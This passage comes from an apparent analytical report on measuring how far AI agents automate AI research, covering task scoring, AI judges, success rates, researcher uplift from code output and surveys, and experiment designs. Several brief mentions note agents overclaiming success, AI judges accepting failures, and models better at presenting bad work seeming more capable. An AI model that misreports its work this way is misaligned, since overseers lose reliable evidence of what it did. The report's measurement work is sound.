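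| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces | Mostly a tool, though it replaces people on some steps |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | Replacement, except for supervision |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Replacement |

Whether tasks score 4 or 5 can make a large difference to research capacity. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and σ between tasks is 0.5. If half the tasks score 4, and supervising each takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, research capacity can rise from 100 to 231, with about a quarter of the researchers' time spent on supervision. If those tasks score 5, they need no supervision, and capacity can rise to 400, the ceiling found earlier.

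Averaging the scores hides this difference. A list with half its tasks at 5 and half at 0 averages 2.5, and so does a list with half at 3 and half at 2, but α is 50% for the first and zero for the second. Reporting the share of tasks at each score is better.

Counting every use of AI as automation would be a bigger mistake. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a usage rate is still weak evidence of how many tasks should be scored 5.

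### Sorting sessions into tasks

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to classify the tokens in its research organization's coding-agent logs from January to August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category grew over the period, and technical help and monitoring runs rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

We would expect growth in every category if α were rising, but it could also happen with a constant α if researchers gave agents more of the work that agents could already do. A small share for planning doesn't show that people did the planning, since a decision to stop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of tokens. Still, people probably did most of the planning. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, and *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI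 Security Institute in November, describes the same division of work across AI companies, although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

A lab also has to decide how to label a session that covers several tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions by users of its coding agent, Claude Code, gives each session the one label that describes it best. This is simple, but if an agent spends an hour writing an experiment and five minutes interpreting the result, the interpretation is not recorded in the labels. Splitting sessions into segments and labeling each one would avoid the problem. Anthropic checked its labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had changed some code.

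The best sign of replacement in OpenAI's data comes from human activity rather than agent activity. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Better documentation or more stable software could have contributed. But technical help was also one of the fastest-growing uses of agents, so agents probably now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give.

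### Judging success

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent examine tasks whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
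|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. So agents can be bad at one kind of coding even though labs use them most for coding, and a list with a single "write code" task wouldn't show this.

Anthropic reports higher success rates. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two to three days.

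Anthropic and OpenAI used different judges and studied different models doing different work, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as good as OpenAI's. Anthropic also grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by length, and an open-ended problem can be short. Anthropic counted a session as successful if Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40% of tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the success rate for all tasks could be from 28% to 68%.

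The measured success rate also depends heavily on the evidence required. *Agentic coding* counts a success as "verified" only when there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code that matches the request. Among sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 28% to 33% met this standard, while 91% to 92% were at least partly successful. For unsupervised agent work, the stricter standard is safer, although it misses successful analysis and planning that leave no such evidence.

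### Models that grade models

Both companies rely on AI judges because people can't read enough transcripts. The judges estimate whether the agent succeeded and how long the task would take a person, and they can be wrong about both.

METR (2026) tested a judge that estimates how long tasks would take a human, using Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. Compared with 34 human estimates, the judge was typically off by a factor of two to three, and its estimates were usually too high. Epoch AI asked three leading models how long code changes in a public OpenAI project would have taken an engineer without AI. The models ranked the changes almost identically, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Each of OpenAI's time bands spans only a factor of two, so a judge that doubled every estimate would put all the two-to-four-hour tasks in the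 four-to-eight-hour band. It is safer to compare one judge's estimates over time than to make any claim about how long a task agents can handle.

Judgments of success have a different bias. METR found that its judge tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. The judge also assessed each transcript separately, so it missed cases where someone undid the work later or started over in a new session.

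A lab can correct for such errors by having people grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts a fraction t of real successes and a fraction f of failures, and reports a success rate q, the true rate is

(q − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge reports a 76% success rate and accepts 95% of real successes. If it also accepts 30% of failures, the true success rate is 71%, and if it accepts half of them, the true rate is 58%. The lab should repeat the check for each new model, because a model that is better at presenting bad work would get more of its failures accepted and seem more capable.

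An agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise," Owen and Bye (2026) gave frontier models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to discover a new training method. At best, the agents achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had published.

### Recording human help

An agent that succeeds only after a person rescues it is a tool for that task, even if it produced most of the output. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. If agents eventually succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 30% without help. The October figure of 35% without help is higher, but help remains important in longer projects. At that rate, agents would complete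 three such tasks in a row without help only 4% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent.

At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude during a task has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex work. Claude's improvement could explain this, but staff may also have stopped watching closely, in which case mistakes would surface later, outside the session. A falling intervention rate is stronger evidence that Claude has improved if the agents' finished work hasn't become more error-prone.

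The number of interventions is also a crude measure, because telling an agent to continue counts the same as pointing out that its whole approach is wrong. *Agentic coding* uses a more informative method, in which a classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session, labels each one as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributes it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These were ordinary users rather than lab researchers, but a lab could apply the method to its own logs. If agents were taking over research direction, the human share of planning decisions would fall.

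The same study has some evidence that people and agents are complements. Sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, about half the rate of users who knew the subject better, even after Anthropic compared only similar work from similar users. If agents could supply all the relevant knowledge, the user's knowledge shouldn't matter. However, Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert, so the true effect of expertise may be smaller.

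### Choosing the next step

Judgment about what to try next is harder to score, because a log shows only what happened after the researcher's actual choice. To test models' judgment, Anthropic took its researchers' sessions on open-ended problems from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

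Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a rate above 50% here doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. A model could do well just by suggesting something different. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. This also suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's proposals, though it could still have a smaller bias.

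Combining the two sets gives a rough estimate of how models would do on ordinary decisions. If 10% of a researcher's decisions were detours, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall. It would win more than half only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more meaningful than either percentage on its own, because the models faced the same moments, but sampling error alone is about eight or nine percentage points for each figure. For now, the models seem more useful for a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher.

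### Weighting the tasks

The overall automated share depends on how much weight each task gets. The table describes a hypothetical lab. The first column of numbers shows the share of each phase that agents do alone, and the others show three possible sets of weights.

| Phase | Done by agents alone | Weight by tokens | Weight by former human time | Weight by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 0% | 1% | 10% | 35% |
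| Design | 10% | 4% | 15% | 25% |
| Build | 80% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| Run | 70% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Analyze | 40% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Communicate | 50% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall automated share | | 71% | 53% | 28% |

Agents do the same work in all three cases, but if we use these shares as α in the task model with a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labor could multiply research capacity by about 12 with the token weights, 4.5 with the time weights and 1.9 with the value weights.

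Token weights are the easiest to get but the least useful, because agents produce most of their tokens on the tasks people give them, which biases the weights toward work agents already do. This bias is probably large in real labs, because coding produces a lot of text and AI helps most with it. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also identifies coding and debugging as the tasks AI could speed up most.

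Time weights fit the task model best, as long as they were measured before agents took over the tasks. If a lab divides its people's time well, a task's share of that time equals the task's output elasticity, for the same reason that cost shares did earlier. If some people's time is worth more than others', the hours should be weighted by pay. In the example, if an hour of deciding costs four times as much as an hour of any other task, the automated share falls from 53% to 41%.

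Value weights should reflect how much research the lab would gain from slightly more work on each task, but managers who rate a task's importance will probably give its total value. For example, a lab that never decided what to work on would achieve almost nothing, yet one more hour of deciding might add very little.

Anthropic's Economic Index applies a similar calculation to the wider economy. It estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting the tasks Claude covers by success rate and by importance within the job. A lab could do the same with Epoch AI's list, although it would have to estimate each task's importance itself.

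### Comparing one month with another

Success rates can fall while agents improve, because people give better agents harder work. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers give them 100 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. The overall rate is 85%. A new model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so researchers give it 100 of each, and the overall rate drops to 73%. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause such short-term fluctuations in its figures.

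The lab can solve this by calculating success separately for each task and difficulty level, then combining the results with the same weights in both periods. It should also rerun the current judge on old logs, because a change of judge could otherwise look like a change in the agents.

The task list has to stay fixed for the comparison, but it will become outdated. Epoch AI notes that agents might not need to write memos for one another if they can communicate in other ways, and that future AI research might not resemble human research. If memo-writing disappeared, that would not mean AI had learned to do it. The lab could report α on both the original list and an updated one, and keep a category for work that fits neither. Once that category grows large, the original list no longer describes the lab's research.

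### Work that the logs miscount

Some of the work in the logs would not have been done without agents. Of eight code changes that METR examined, the staff member wouldn't have made 3.5 without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated human time. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Counting those four years as work that agents took over from people would be a mistake, because nobody had been doing it. If tasks are weighted by the time people used to spend on them, such work correctly adds nothing to the automated share, even though the lab benefits from it.

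Agents' logs also omit much of the work of reviewing what agents produce. A session may end when the agent submits its code, but a colleague then has to read it. Some respondents to the 2025 survey spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to debug and clean up its code. If an agent does a task that would take a person three hours and the review takes an hour, the lab saves two hours of human time. Some of this review can also be automated. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

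Other work leaves no agent log, because researchers think on walks, argue in meetings and read papers without using an agent. If the analyst leaves these tasks out, the automated share will be too high. In the hypothetical lab, dropping the "decide" phase would raise the share based on human time from 53% to 59%.

Incomplete logs can also make the share too low. *Agentic coding* covers only interactive sessions, so it omits a substantial amount of activity that involves no person. In a lab, those unattended runs may be where agents come closest to replacing researchers.

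### Tracking researchers' time

Chan and colleagues propose a time-tracking metric that fills many of these gaps. Software, possibly using AI, would classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would separate ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, from directing agents, reviewing their output and debugging their behavior. The lab would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity.

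In the example below, two labs have identical agent logs, in which agents write nearly all the code, and both start from a 40-hour week.

| Hours per researcher per week | Before agents | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Directing agents | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Reviewing agents' output | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Analysis, meetings and other work | 14 | 15 | 12 |

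Agents have removed 16 hours of coding in each lab. Lab A's researchers spend seven of those hours managing agents and most of the other nine choosing and designing experiments. Lab B's researchers have mainly replaced coding with managing agents, which takes 19 hours and leaves them three fewer hours for everything else. Lab B may still benefit overall if it gets much more code.

Chan and colleagues consider a shift from ordinary research to working with AI strong evidence of automation. The example suggests that the kind of work also matters. If people spend many hours reviewing agents' output, the agents still depend on them. The evidence for replacement would be stronger if those hours later fell without an increase in errors.

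Time tracking misses thinking done away from the screen, and it doesn't measure effort. An hour of checking unfamiliar code may be more tiring than an hour of writing it. Time use can also change because the company has new priorities. Employees may object to software that watches their screens, and detailed results could reveal a lab's research plans to competitors. Short surveys would be less intrusive, and METR (2026) plans to explore them, along with data on how people use their time. OpenAI included researchers' time allocation among the measures in its November report.

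Time records are most useful when they don't match the logs. If agents succeed at a task on their own but people still spend as many hours on it as before, the lab may have too little AI labor to cover the task, or its researchers may not trust the results. Giving some teams more agent time would help distinguish these explanations. The hours people spend on the task should fall if AI labor was scarce and stay about the same if trust was the problem.

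## Inferring researcher productivity from code output and surveys

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher produces. It differs from the automated task share because agents could do half of a lab's research tasks and still add little, if people spend the saved time on unimportant work. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so analysts infer it from how much code a lab's staff produce and from what the staff report. Estimates for Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4.

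### Eight times as much code

Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026, the share was above 80%. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to uplift. If engineers merge eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People could be writing as much code as before or almost none, because that 20% includes auto-generated code and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's records don't identify as Claude's.

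The eightfold increase in lines of code is more useful, although Anthropic considers it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so staff have no direct reason to inflate the number. But coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold.

### Kwa's estimate

In the July 2026 note cited earlier, Kwa estimates the serial uplift that the eightfold increase implies. Serial uplift is the factor by which researchers without AI would have to speed up everything they do to match what they achieve with it. Parallel uplift is the factor by which the lab would have to multiply its headcount instead. Parallel uplift should be larger, since extra people have to coordinate with one another.

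Suppose a researcher spent a fraction β of the week coding before AI. AI multiplies the researcher's code output by C and does nothing for other work. With a Cobb–Douglas production function, the split of the week stays the same and uplift is

U = C^β.

If coding took half the week, the uplift U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa asked people for their estimates of coding's share and used one half, which was roughly the median answer. The choice matters a lot, since uplift would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of the week and 4.29 if it took 70%. Uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the week.

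In the CES version, researchers can change how they divide their time. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If researchers divide their time so as to produce the most research, uplift is

U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1)).

Code output depends on both speed and hours. If coding takes a fraction t of the week after AI arrives, then C = g·t/β. The best choice of t is

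t = β·g^(σ − 1) / [β·g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β],

and substituting this into the equation for C gives

C = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

With C = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ leads to one coding speed-up, one new time share and one uplift:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time spent coding (t) | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
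| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The speed-up varies widely down the table, while uplift barely changes. When σ is 0.5, researchers who can code quickly run short of ideas and analysis, so they shift most of their time to that work. To produce eight times the code in a third of the hours, they must code 23 times as fast. The last of that code is worth little, but other work now gets 83% of the week instead of 50%. When σ is 2, code substitutes well for other work, and researchers spend most of the week on it. Part of the eightfold increase then comes from more hours of coding, so the speed-up is only 4.8.

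As METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates, the two effects almost cancel because 8 happens to be close to the square of e, about 7.39. For σ near 1, a change in σ alters the logarithm of uplift by approximately

β(1 − β) · [(ln C)²/2 − ln C] · (σ − 1),

and the term in square brackets is zero when C equals e². So the cancellation is a coincidence of the current data. Kwa's extrapolation suggests that Anthropic's code output had passed ten times its old level by the end of June, and at tenfold the estimates for σ between 0.5 and 2 run from 2.9 to 3.4. At twentyfold, they would run from 3.4 to 6.0, and an analyst would need to know σ.

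The formula also holds σ constant over a very large change in the time needed to write code. Cunningham (2025) warns that this assumption becomes riskier as time savings grow, and prefers to trace how the time people spend on a task changes as the task gets faster.

### What time records would add

These figures rule out perfect complements. As the first section explained, if coding and other research work were perfect complements, even instantaneous coding could at most double a researcher's output, so researchers could use at most twice as much code.

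Time records could narrow σ much further. With β = 0.5, the equations above rearrange to

g = C/(2t) and σ = 1 + ln[t/(1 − t)] / ln g.

If Anthropic found that its researchers now spend 30% of their time on coding, the speed-up would be 13 and σ would be 0.67. At 60%, the speed-up would be 6.7 and σ would be 1.21. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that the speed-up is below 23 and that coding still takes more than 17% of the week, in which case σ is at least 0.5.

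The calculation depends on what counts as coding. Suppose researchers write code for 10% of the week and spend another 20% directing agents and reviewing the agents' code. That 20% also goes into producing code, so the right share is 30%. An analyst who used 10% would get a speed-up of 40 and a σ of 0.40.

Even a precise estimate of this σ, which concerns two kinds of work by the same person, wouldn't settle whether agents can replace researchers.

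### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than changing the code for an expensive training run. Kwa's second version therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts. The speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so when low-stakes code becomes eight times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes twice as fast. The elasticity between the two kinds of code is 0.5, which makes them complements, and coding still takes half the week in total. Total lines still rise eightfold, but a larger share of them are low-stakes.

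| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speed-up | High-stakes speed-up | Uplift, Kwa | Uplift, consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in the note. Kwa's formulas for how researchers divide their coding time and for the value of the code are consistent with each other only when the low-stakes share is 50%. At 90%, for instance, the value formula implies that researchers should have spent only 75% of their coding time on low-stakes code before AI. Using weights that match the assumed time shares reverses the trend in the table but changes the range only slightly, from 2.33–2.66 to 2.40–2.76, so the conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 still holds.

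### How much of the new code is real

The bigger doubts are about the eightfold figure itself. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's randomized trial of early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Kwa divides 8 by a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, to get a 4.4-fold increase in real code. This lowers uplift to 2.09 in the simple model and to between 1.84 and 2.08 in the version with two kinds of code (1.92 to 2.07 with consistent weights).

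Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two in this rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when the rise began and newer models don't seem much wordier. The argument is sensible, but Kwa acknowledges a gap in it, which is that when coding becomes very fast, people stop reading and trimming the code.

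Wordiness would also weaken the lower bound on σ. With a 4.4-fold increase, a σ of 0.3 requires a coding speed-up of 20 and an 11% share of time spent coding. These values are far easier to believe than the speed-up of 114 and the 3.5% share in the earlier table.

Some of the code may work perfectly well and hardly matter. METR staff have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical analysis as a single sanity check. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls work a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it cheap. The note distinguishes three measures of uplift:

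- uplift on old tasks, which is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI;
- uplift in value, which is how much more their work is worth once they have rearranged their time;
- uplift on new tasks, which is how much longer their present work would take without AI.

Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. AI then cuts the time per code change to one hour, and the engineer keeps splitting the day equally. The old day's work, four documents and 0.8 of a code change, now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work, four of each, would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. The value of a day's work is now 2.24 times what it was.

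*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering from a model in which people divide their time to get the most value. Kwa's formula gives the right answer in the example, since code output rose fivefold and the square root of 5 is 2.24. The formula therefore already allows for extra code being worth less, provided people choose sensibly what to write.

Kwa also estimates a minimum value for such code. Most METR staff get less than a 25-fold speed-up on it. A researcher who spends an hour on this work instead of writing core code by hand presumably expects at least as much value from it. So code that would have taken 25 hours to write by hand is worth at least one hour of core work, which makes each hour of hand coding it replaces worth at least 4% of an hour of core work.

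This inference fails if researchers write code for reasons other than advancing their research. Many people enjoy coding more now that they can use agents, and companies encourage them to use AI. Either could increase code output without adding to research, and the problem may grow as agents get better.

Changes in who counts as a contributor could also distort the figure for code per contributor. Anthropic counts everyone who has written code in the previous twelve months. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the figure would rise without anyone becoming more productive, and if salespeople started coding, it would fall. Kwa considers a large distortion unlikely. The eightfold increase is also an average, and gains are probably uneven. If half the contributors wrote 15 times as much code and the other half wrote the same amount as before, the average increase would still be eightfold,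 but average uplift would be 2.44 instead of 2.83.

The next table applies several of these corrections to the simple model, with coding at half the week.

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 | 2.83 |
| Wordiness of 1.83 | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Wordiness of 2.57, the top of the trial's range | 3.1 | 1.76 |
| Half of the code is worth a tenth as much | 4.4 | 2.10 |
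| Wordiness of 1.5, and about half of the code nearly worthless | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Wordiness of 1.83, but other work also 1.3 times as fast | 4.4 | 2.38 |

The fifth row is based on Nate Rush's comments on a draft of the note. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa updated too much on one metric, and gives more weight than Kwa does to the question of who counts as a contributor. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa considers an uplift above 2 more likely than not. Plausible corrections easily bring the figure to 2 or below, so a range of about 1.6 to 2.8 seems a fairer reading of the code data.

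The estimates that Epoch AI collected for a public OpenAI project, mentioned in the previous section, offer a partial check. AI judges estimated how long the work of 41 core contributors would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days when these people contributed, up from 1% in late 2025. But it was under 12 hours on three quarters of the days when they contributed, which is hard to reconcile with a typical eightfold increase, although they may have written other code elsewhere on the same days. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

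### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In its April system card for the model, a report on capabilities and risks, Anthropic also gives a geometric mean of about four times and describes a wide spread of answers. Anthropic later said the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

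The poll fits the code data only if AI helped with much more than code. In the first quarter, code output was 5.8 times its old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4 in the simple model. To reach the poll's figure of 4, researchers would also have had to do everything else, including thinking and meetings, about 2.8 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubted that the poll measured serial uplift. His own low-confidence guess in April was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The system card did not include the exact question or say how long people spent answering it. A researcher whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI is also not necessarily four times as productive.

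A survey by METR (2026) tried to separate the two. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer the respondents' tasks would take without AI. Three others were about value:

- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
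- how many people with the same skills, but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace the respondent;
- what fraction of the value of their work respondents would still have produced without AI.

The median was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, since people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them easier. But the questions about months and about the fraction of value should have produced the same answers and didn't. METR also expected the hiring question to produce larger numbers than the question about months, because several people have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this. If respondents can't distinguish these quantities, differences of a few tenths between surveys mean little.

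Anthropic's question resembles METR's speed question more than its value questions. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents thought about their current tasks, even though the poll asked about projects they would have pursued anyway. If the ratio of value uplift to speed uplift were the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, Anthropic's median of 4 would correspond to a value uplift between 1.9 and 2.7. That is close to Kwa's range, though the two groups of workers differ and the adjustment removes only one source of error.

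Self-reports have other biases, most of which inflate the answers. In METR's trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents answered at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

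METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. They may also have overcorrected. METR used the seven staff members' transcripts described in the previous section to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code. It treated these estimates as a soft upper limit on true uplift.

Respondents also put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. A constant bias would affect the levels more than the trend, so the rise over the year is probably real. However, respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory. METR plans to survey the same people again, which would test their forecasts.

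METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, about value. They already have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost. OpenAI took a similar approach when it asked how much headcount a team would trade for frontier agents, and the median answer implied an uplift of about 1.7.

### Why uplift can't separate tools from replacements

Suppose 100 researchers with agents produce 283 units of research, where 100 people without AI produced 100. Uplift is 2.83 whether the agents depend on the people or not. In one lab, agents work only under a researcher's direction, so if a researcher leaves, the lab loses 2.83 units. In another, agents work alone and produce 183 units however many people the lab employs, so a researcher who leaves takes away only one. AI has nearly tripled what an additional researcher adds in the first lab and left it unchanged in the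 second. (The example ignores experimental compute.)

A lab may also cut jobs even when each researcher becomes more valuable. In the first lab, 35 researchers with agents could do what 100 used to do. If each researcher costs $2 million a year and needs $500,000 worth of agents, the old budget of $200 million pays for 80 researchers, who produce 226 units. The lab will employ more than 100 only if its research budget rises above $250 million.

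Besides the test for faster progress described earlier, Anthropic's safety policy has a test for substitution, which AI would meet if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Part of the evidence was that the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of 886 everyday uses. In an Anthropic survey, only one of 18 people thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, although staff put the uplift from the same model at about 4.

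METR's hiring question removes the respondent and their agents together, so people in both hypothetical labs could truthfully answer 2.83. A survey could better distinguish the labs by asking managers how much research the team would lose if one person left and the rest of the team kept the same total amount of agent time. The answer would be 2.83 researchers' worth of pre-AI output in the first lab and 1 in the second.

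## Running experiments that vary human and AI input

The two labs in the last example had the same uplift, but losing a researcher reduced output nearly three times as much at one as at the other. To find out which kind of lab it is, a company has to change the number of people, keep the agents the same and measure what happens to output. Ordinary records rarely show one changing without the other. When a better model arrives, agents can do more tasks, AI labor gets cheaper, and the lab buys chips and hires people, all within a few months. Whitfill and Wu had the same problem with wages, chip prices and compute, which moved together for a decade.

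Random assignment separates these causes. If a lab randomly chooses which teams get more agents this month, all teams still use the same models, so the automated task share (α) doesn't differ between them. In the earlier accounting example, a σ of 1.5 with a fixed list of tasks fit the spending data exactly as well as a σ of 0.5 with a growing list. An experiment would distinguish the two, because eight times as much AI labor would raise research capacity by 73% if σ is 1.5 but only 21% if it is 0.5.

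### Random allotments to teams

The most informative experiment would randomize people, AI labor and experimental compute across teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose a version that varies only research labor and experimental compute, and warn that it would be expensive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomizing researchers' compute budgets to see how much they can discover with less compute. It adds that testing whether the discoveries work at full scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organizations could do it.

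To test whether AI agents substitute for or complement human researchers, a lab would need at least four groups of teams with the same experimental compute. One group keeps its usual resources, another gets more people, a third gets more AI labor, and the fourth gets more of both. Repeating the experiment with more compute would show whether the answer depends on how scarce compute is.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper design that uses AI labor in place of human labor. This is a reasonable way to learn how cognitive labor and compute combine, provided agents use experiments about as well as people do. But the design assumes that agents substitute for people, so it can't test whether they do.

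Even a well-randomized experiment can give misleading results. If teams with extra agents share what they find, the other teams improve too, and the measured effect is too small. The effect is too large if the extra agents fill the queue for chips and slow the other teams down. A month may also be too short for a team to reorganize around its new resources, so the result would describe only short-run substitution. If teams already run as many agents as they want, a larger allotment changes nothing, and the lab would have to ration agents in the comparison group, which researchers would resent.

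### The doubling rule

The lab can use results from the four groups to find out whether σ is above or below 1 without knowing prices, cost shares or α. It multiplies the gain from doubling people alone by the gain from doubling AI labor alone, then compares the product with the gain from doubling both. The inputs are gross complements if the product is smaller and gross substitutes if it is larger.

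With equal weights and constant returns to scale, doubling both human and AI input doubles output. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, doubling either input alone multiplies output by 1.33, and the product of the two separate gains is 1.78, less than the 2 from doubling both. If σ is 2, each gain is 1.46 and the product is 2.12, more than 2. If σ is 1, the product is exactly 2.

The weights don't have to be equal. In the CES function, let a be the weight on people and let x stand for 2^ρ. The product of the separate gains is

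[x + a(1 − a)(x − 1)²]^(1/ρ),

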